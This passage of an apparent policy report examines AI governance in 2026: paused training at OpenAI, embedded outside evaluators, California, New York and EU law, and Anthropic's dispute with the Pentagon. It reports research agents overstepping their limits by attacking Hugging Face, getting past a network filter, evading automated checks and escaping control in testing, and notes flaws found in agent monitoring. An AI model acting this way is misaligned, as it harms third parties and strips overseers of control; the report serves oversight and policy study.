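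Members of the SSC could also examine the evidence in confidence and announce whether the dismissals had anything to do with safety reporting, without revealing private details. Directors who depend on staff for warnings have their own reason to want this settled. OpenAI has endorsed the letter's main recommendations and says it is finalising contracts for outside assessors to work inside the company, but those assessors will learn little from staff who are afraid to talk to them.

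### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what its agents had done, but a company can stop a model completely only if it keeps track of every copy. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models responsible was shut down. On 29 July they found one more version still running.

Wider pauses followed. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The table shows what OpenAI did.

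| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Who ordered it | Stated test for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| August: pauses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models meant for release | OpenAI | New safeguards, which OpenAI first tested by attacking them itself |
| August: holds back its largest training run until 28 August | OpenAI | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards, and more evidence that the models follow human intentions |
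| September: pauses training of its most capable models | OpenAI | Confidence that it has additional safeguards |
| September: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own bar for safety |

No regulator, court, trust or stockholder is known to have compelled any of these steps at either company, though there was certainly pressure. The Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but it attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Whether the SSC asked for any of the pauses is not public.

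A voluntary pause has the great advantage of speed. California's attorney general took until November to sue, and a court will need much longer to order anything. The disadvantage is that the same company decides when to stop, what would justify starting again, and whether it has met that standard. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence, and two days later it restarted the run. The checks had been going on for weeks and may well have been complete by then, but OpenAI had not stated a standard that anyone could compare the results with, and the term "confidence" in the September statement is even vaguer.

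September's events can support either view of the August pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused much more. A critic could say, probably correctly, that the company had resumed too early, because its agents were still getting past its restrictions. OpenAI could answer, also probably correctly, that it responded far better than in June, when staff saw agents misbehaving and let them carry on.

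OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also driven the attack on Hugging Face, where agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI therefore applied a lesson from that attack to a model it could have sold.

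The company could make its next pause easier to trust without acting any more slowly. The person who stops a run should be free to do so at once and on little evidence. The company should then publish what it must show before restarting, and someone other than the managers waiting for the model should judge whether it has met those requirements. At OpenAI, the obvious candidate is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), although its power over training, unlike its power over releases, remains uncertain.

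## What can outside evaluators and auditors see and stop?

Whoever decides whether a paused model may restart needs to know what the model does and how the staff have handled it. OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees learn most of this from the companies' own managers. Outside experts can give them a second source in one of three roles. Testers find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Auditors check whether the company followed its rules and whether its safety claims hold up. Approvers decide whether the company may go ahead. Outsiders now do a good deal of testing and some auditing, but almost no approving.

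### Testing, auditing and approving

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example in which researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The researchers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but further analysis showed otherwise.

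Outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). An evaluator with only a few days might stop at the first answer they find. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term, so developers could offer very little.

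Even a thorough test of a model can't show whether managers carried out the reviews they promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices too. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports partly do this. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later published two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. The second took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, presumably in response to METR's comments.

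That section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as an internal survey of how staff used its models, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A review of this kind examines the company's argument about risk, but it does not establish who in the company knew of a problem and who approved the decision.

Dario Amodei has also called for outside approval. In a June 2026 essay, he argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had proved that AI models were now strategically important tools. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency, modelled on the one that certifies American aircraft, could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. *Coordinated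 Pausing*, an earlier proposal, includes a private version in which one auditor tests several developers' models and the developers agree to pause if a model fails. No developer is known to have given an outside evaluator the power to trigger such a pause.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Korbak and colleagues reminded the company of this promise after it dismissed them.

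The companies were more cautious in negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with competing developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) tests and audits its security at least once a year, which makes theft less likely, but evaluators will still remember ideas they saw at one developer when they work with another.

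On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or certain details of how the models are built. Anthropic can redact information in narrow categories like these, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Its reports can cover incidents and company practices as well as models, so the arrangement allows real auditing.

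Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It has compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, but this overstates METR's power. A bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't remove the inspector. METR can only report what it finds, and Anthropic has no legal obligation to continue the arrangement.

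METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. If a reviewer in the lowest tier publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic refused permission.

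### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. It linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, but the suit is unlikely to have prompted the agreements, because one of the four assessors had published its terms three days earlier.

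| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
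| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; a public report, with the full version going to the SSC |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' announcements show more clearly what these protocols mean in practice.

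Each assessment has an agreed scope, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The first phase consists of useful tests, but it leaves to OpenAI the questions an auditor might ask, such as who approved restarting the cyber evaluations on 7 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment for early 2027, which would come closer to an audit because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release models.

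Assessors working on site at OpenAI may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on what they are assessing. None of them gets access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Auditors need staff messages to learn who knew about a warning and when, though testers can do without them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

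If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and to the SSC, or take a concern directly to the committee. The SSC will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the SSC can halt a release, which Transluce can't, and there is no public sign that the SSC has its own analysts.

**Conversations with staff.** OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

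Employees can be mistaken, so it makes sense to check what they say. But the rule on unapproved contacts removes the confidentiality that a worried employee needs. Under Apollo's terms, employees like the two who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack could not discuss the matter fully with the assessor without the company knowing. METR had proposed private interviews with staff, according to NDTV. The dismissal of three employees who had worked with outside organisations makes the need for such interviews more obvious.

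**Conflicts of interest.** The protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which normally delay moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. For example, Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed employees, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. The prospect of a sale can also create a conflict. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests independence, but OpenAI remains a possible buyer, and an assessor that might one day want to sell has a reason not to offend it.

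OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls what its report concludes but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from such a model.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that managers broke a rule.

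These terms are still better than those of OpenAI's pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs.

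### How independent are they?

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but pays it nothing else. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of the developer; for instance, they may not hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These rules avoid the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies face when the companies they rate pay their fees.

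But an evaluator also depends on access, and one that refuses money may still lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, though Anthropic's trustees have a say over who reviews its risk reports. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. It may reject someone for good security reasons, but outsiders would struggle to tell such a rejection from one meant to exclude a tough critic.

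Short contracts add to the pressure on evaluators to please management. OpenAI can drop an inconvenient assessor by letting a six-week pilot expire. A fixed term of several years, renewable by the SSC or Anthropic's trustees, would reduce that pressure. The evaluator should also have the right to return and test any repair. Neither company has announced that a bad finding would require it to stop training or delay a release.

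### Audits under state law

A legal duty to be audited would at least still apply if a developer fell out with a particular auditor. Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic supported, provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a company kept its rules, but usually only after the company has made the important decisions. For example, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its highest danger level in cybersecurity.

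Two California bills deal with auditors. As it stood in 2025, AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A registry helps expose bad auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient auditor registered. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have gone further by having the state designate private bodies to certify developers and by giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm.

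SB 813 resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Hadfield is the law professor who spoke with Anthropic about its trust, and Clark, then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. SB 813, however, would have made certification voluntary.

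Private regulators could pay more than a ministry and hire people who understand the technology. They could also compete by being lenient, since the companies they regulate are their customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences from regulators that fail. Checking results is feasible for frequent harms such as minor accidents or fraud.

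Judging regulators by their record is much harder when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose one regulator's clients together run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and a stricter regulator's clients run a 0.1 per cent risk. The lenient regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for the strict one. A government that looked only at the record could hardly tell them apart, although the lenient regulator's clients pose ten times the risk. To do so, it would have to examine the regulators' methods and repeat some of their tests, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them.

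### Access without a veto

Evaluators with no power to stop a model have already made a difference. Developers have fixed flaws these evaluators found, and METR expected Anthropic to revise a risk report. A written finding may also reach people with more power than its author. Directors who receive it can't later claim they weren't told, and a state that sues the company may be able to obtain it.

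The prospect of publication can also influence a decision, if enough of the finding will become public. Suppose an early release would earn a developer $300 million, but public proof that it had ignored a danger would cost it $1 billion. If assessors have a 60 per cent chance of finding the danger and can publish whatever they find, the expected cost is $600 million, so the developer does better to wait. Now suppose that, because of redactions and limits on scope, a published finding has only a 40 per cent chance of convincing anyone. The expected cost falls to $240 million, which is less than the developer would earn by releasing early.

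Critics think the OpenAI programme may mainly benefit the company's reputation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the objection. People could easily mistake a favourable report on one training run for a verdict on the whole company. Legislators might then see less need for compulsory audits, and the public would be worse off than if it knew there was no report.

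Even wide access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they see. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

The critics have a stronger case against OpenAI's first phase than against Anthropic's arrangement with METR, because METR can examine Anthropic's practices and publish without the company's approval. In OpenAI's first phase, Transluce's best chance of influencing a decision is the unredacted report it will give to the SSC. The public won't see that report, so it may never learn whether the committee acted on a warning.

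## Which decisions does the law take out of the developer's hands?

The law takes very few decisions out of the developer's hands. California, New York and the European Union all regulate the most powerful AI models, but none requires a company to get an official's approval before it trains or releases one. They require developers to write down how they will manage dangerous capabilities, follow those plans, and report certain incidents.

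### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

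SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The developer decides what to promise on each. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on that model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. This report is the closest SB 53 comes to a precondition for release, but no official has to read it before the model is released.

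Internal use doesn't trigger the report, because a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to someone else. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property.

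Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded automated checks, so the state could argue that this part applied. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and that nothing they did came close to a catastrophe as the law defines it.

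In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would cover decisions that SB 53 now leaves to management, such as OpenAI's choice to run its cyber tests without reading the agents' reasoning.

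SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing safety staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rule does not cover warnings to outside evaluators, so the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October would get little help from it for anything they told METR, though it might protect warnings they gave their managers.

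### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's $500 million revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) but gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

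New York is also creating a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The department has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because officials could respond to evasive frameworks without waiting for a new statute.

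Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the company's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that it will. The company must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

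The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set and justify in their own frameworks. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the European market.

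Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A request for information must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. The model stays on sale while the company responds. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's powers apply much more readily to a product like ChatGPT than to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

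| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Breaking one's own framework; misleading statements about catastrophic risk; punishing protected warnings | Breaking the act's safety and transparency duties | Selling a model without meeting the safety duties; defying an order to restrict or recall it |
| Needs a prior step | Release: a published framework and a report on the model | Release: a published safety framework | Release: risk assessment and safeguards; under the Code, a report to the AI Office |
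| Must be reported | Critical incidents, in 15 days or 24 hours; assessments of risk from internal use | Safety incidents, in 72 hours | Reaching the threshold, in two weeks; serious incidents, in 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Left to the developer | Whether to train, use or release a model, and how much risk to accept | The same | Whether to train a model and, unless the Commission objects, how much risk to accept |
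| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | European Commission |

For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion. The American maximums would be trivial for such a company unless a court counted a great many separate violations.

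### What legislators took out

The legislatures of California and New York both passed stronger limits first. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition, but amendments removed it after Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

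That complaint has some merit, because a developer can't know in advance what a court will call unreasonable and might abandon a useful model to be safe. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to carmakers and doctors, and a prohibition would have given a judge a clear ground for stopping a release. Without that prohibition, a developer that openly publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied with SB 53, however dangerous its model is.

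SB 53 became milder as it went through the legislature. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing trade time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the enacted law does not require them. Amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to another analysis, by the California Legislature. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to another State Assembly analysis.

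SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A federal customer may therefore be able to release a developer from a duty that the state imposed to protect the public.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

These laws commonly make companies write rules for themselves and then hold them to those rules. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends this approach on the grounds that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but the public may suffer serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on developers' expertise for now and produces evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

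Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment, unless it had misled customers or investors. Now California can sue it for the breach alone. The law makes an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for breaches of the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still be liable.

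Holding developers to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that delivers nine of the ten safeguards it promised has broken the law, but it would have complied if it had promised and delivered only five. The framework that OpenAI wrote for California and the EU may be an example, since it omits the company's older duty to halt development.

The fine is unlikely to be why developers make weak promises. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large", and far less than many safeguards cost. A company's lawyers probably worry more that a proven breach would help investors, customers or other states sue. If so, raising the fine without specifying what a framework must contain could weaken the promises further. Minimum standards would help more, and New York's new office may be able to set some. Singer and colleagues say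 California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

### Has anyone enforced these laws?

The first known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a High cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

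According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. That defence is weak, because a promise hardly limits a company that can decide what it means on the day it would otherwise break it. But the framework may have meant what OpenAI says, and only a court could decide whether it did. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

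In September the Midas Project made a second, stronger set of accusations. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological and other such weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

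OpenAI said it complies with the law. It had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated. If OpenAI never assigned the levels, it probably broke its official framework. If it assigned them but did not disclose them, it may have breached the duty to summarise its results. Its best defence against that second charge is that a summary need not include a number.

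No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, the complaint's heading cited older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Those laws offer the state more than the fines SB 53 provides for. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for court orders changing OpenAI's conduct and for any profits from that conduct. A judge could therefore tell OpenAI how to run its tests, which nobody can do under SB 53.

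The California Attorney General's Office says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents, and not all of them were cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each loss of control once against both named defendants, the total would be about $400,000, so the orders and the profits matter far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

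In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). At the end of September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it may be able to treat a false safety promise as one, even in states with no AI law. An investigation obliges companies to answer questions, but it doesn't stop them from training or releasing models.

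### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

The board committee changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety committees. The outside auditor would be a bigger change. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord, but none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own rules. Gizmodo reported that in October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton can press companies to do more, but the accord gives him no way to penalize them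 if they refuse.

The accord could still acquire some legal weight indirectly, if a company advertised its compliance and didn't comply.

### Should a regulator approve models in advance?

Some industry leaders have asked for more than this. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, and in 2026 Dario Amodei called for one that could block dangerous models. Requiring approval in advance lets an agency act before harm occurs, and it doesn't put a cautious developer at a disadvantage if its rivals need approval too.

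John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good objection to a fixed list of tests, but a regulator could instead judge each model on current evidence. That would give the regulator wide discretion, which a government could abuse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies without keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them. In a related argument for wide release, OpenAI's Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that society should build resilience to AI as it made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times. But European countries also require official approval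 of a new type of car before anyone may sell it, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI should be licensed. And society can build resilience only to dangers that arrive slowly enough for it to learn.

Approval is also expensive, so it makes sense only for models that could do enormous harm. Suppose a review delays a release at a cost of $200 million. If the worst plausible accident would cost $1 billion, the review is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of preventing that accident. If the worst accident would cost $100 billion, a 0.2 per cent chance is enough. A licensing law with a low threshold would mostly delay harmless products, and would give the regulator too many applications to review any of them properly.

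Finding people who can read them is hard in any case. *Trust but Verify* had one writer who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another who has joined Anthropic, and an adviser who now works at OpenAI. A regulator that recruits from such a small group will understand the technology, but its staff may expect their next job to be at a company they license. New York's Department of Financial Services has long faced the same problem with banks. It licenses them as companies and does not approve every loan. Licensing developers this way would need fewer reviews than licensing models, and losing the licence would be a far more serious threat than a $1 million fine.

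The hardest question is which decision should need approval. Requiring approval for releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Requiring it for training runs would cover such models, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. The regulator could instead approve the developer's safeguards, such as how well it isolates its tests, who watches the agents and who can stop them. Those safeguards were weak at OpenAI in July, and an inspector could have found most of the weaknesses without predicting anything about the model.

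## May a government customer decide how a model is used?

State and European laws are meant to make developers more careful. In 2026, by contrast, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pushed Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. When the company refused, the department labelled it a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

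### What the contract allowed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

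Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through its contract. It could not see the department's prompts, and once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not alter it or switch it off. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that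 existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as indispensable rather than dangerous and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

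Amodei answered in public on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

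The formal designation of 3 March rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael complained about Anthropic's statements to the press, but he also made two complaints about military operations. One was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, says media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to using Claude in that operation.

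Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that in December the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions. But a commander could reasonably prefer the ban. Officers can plan around a fixed rule, whereas an exception that depends on a phone call leaves part of the decision with a company during an operation.

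### Two courts, two answers

The department made its designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. The statutes are section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces and the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under FASCSA.

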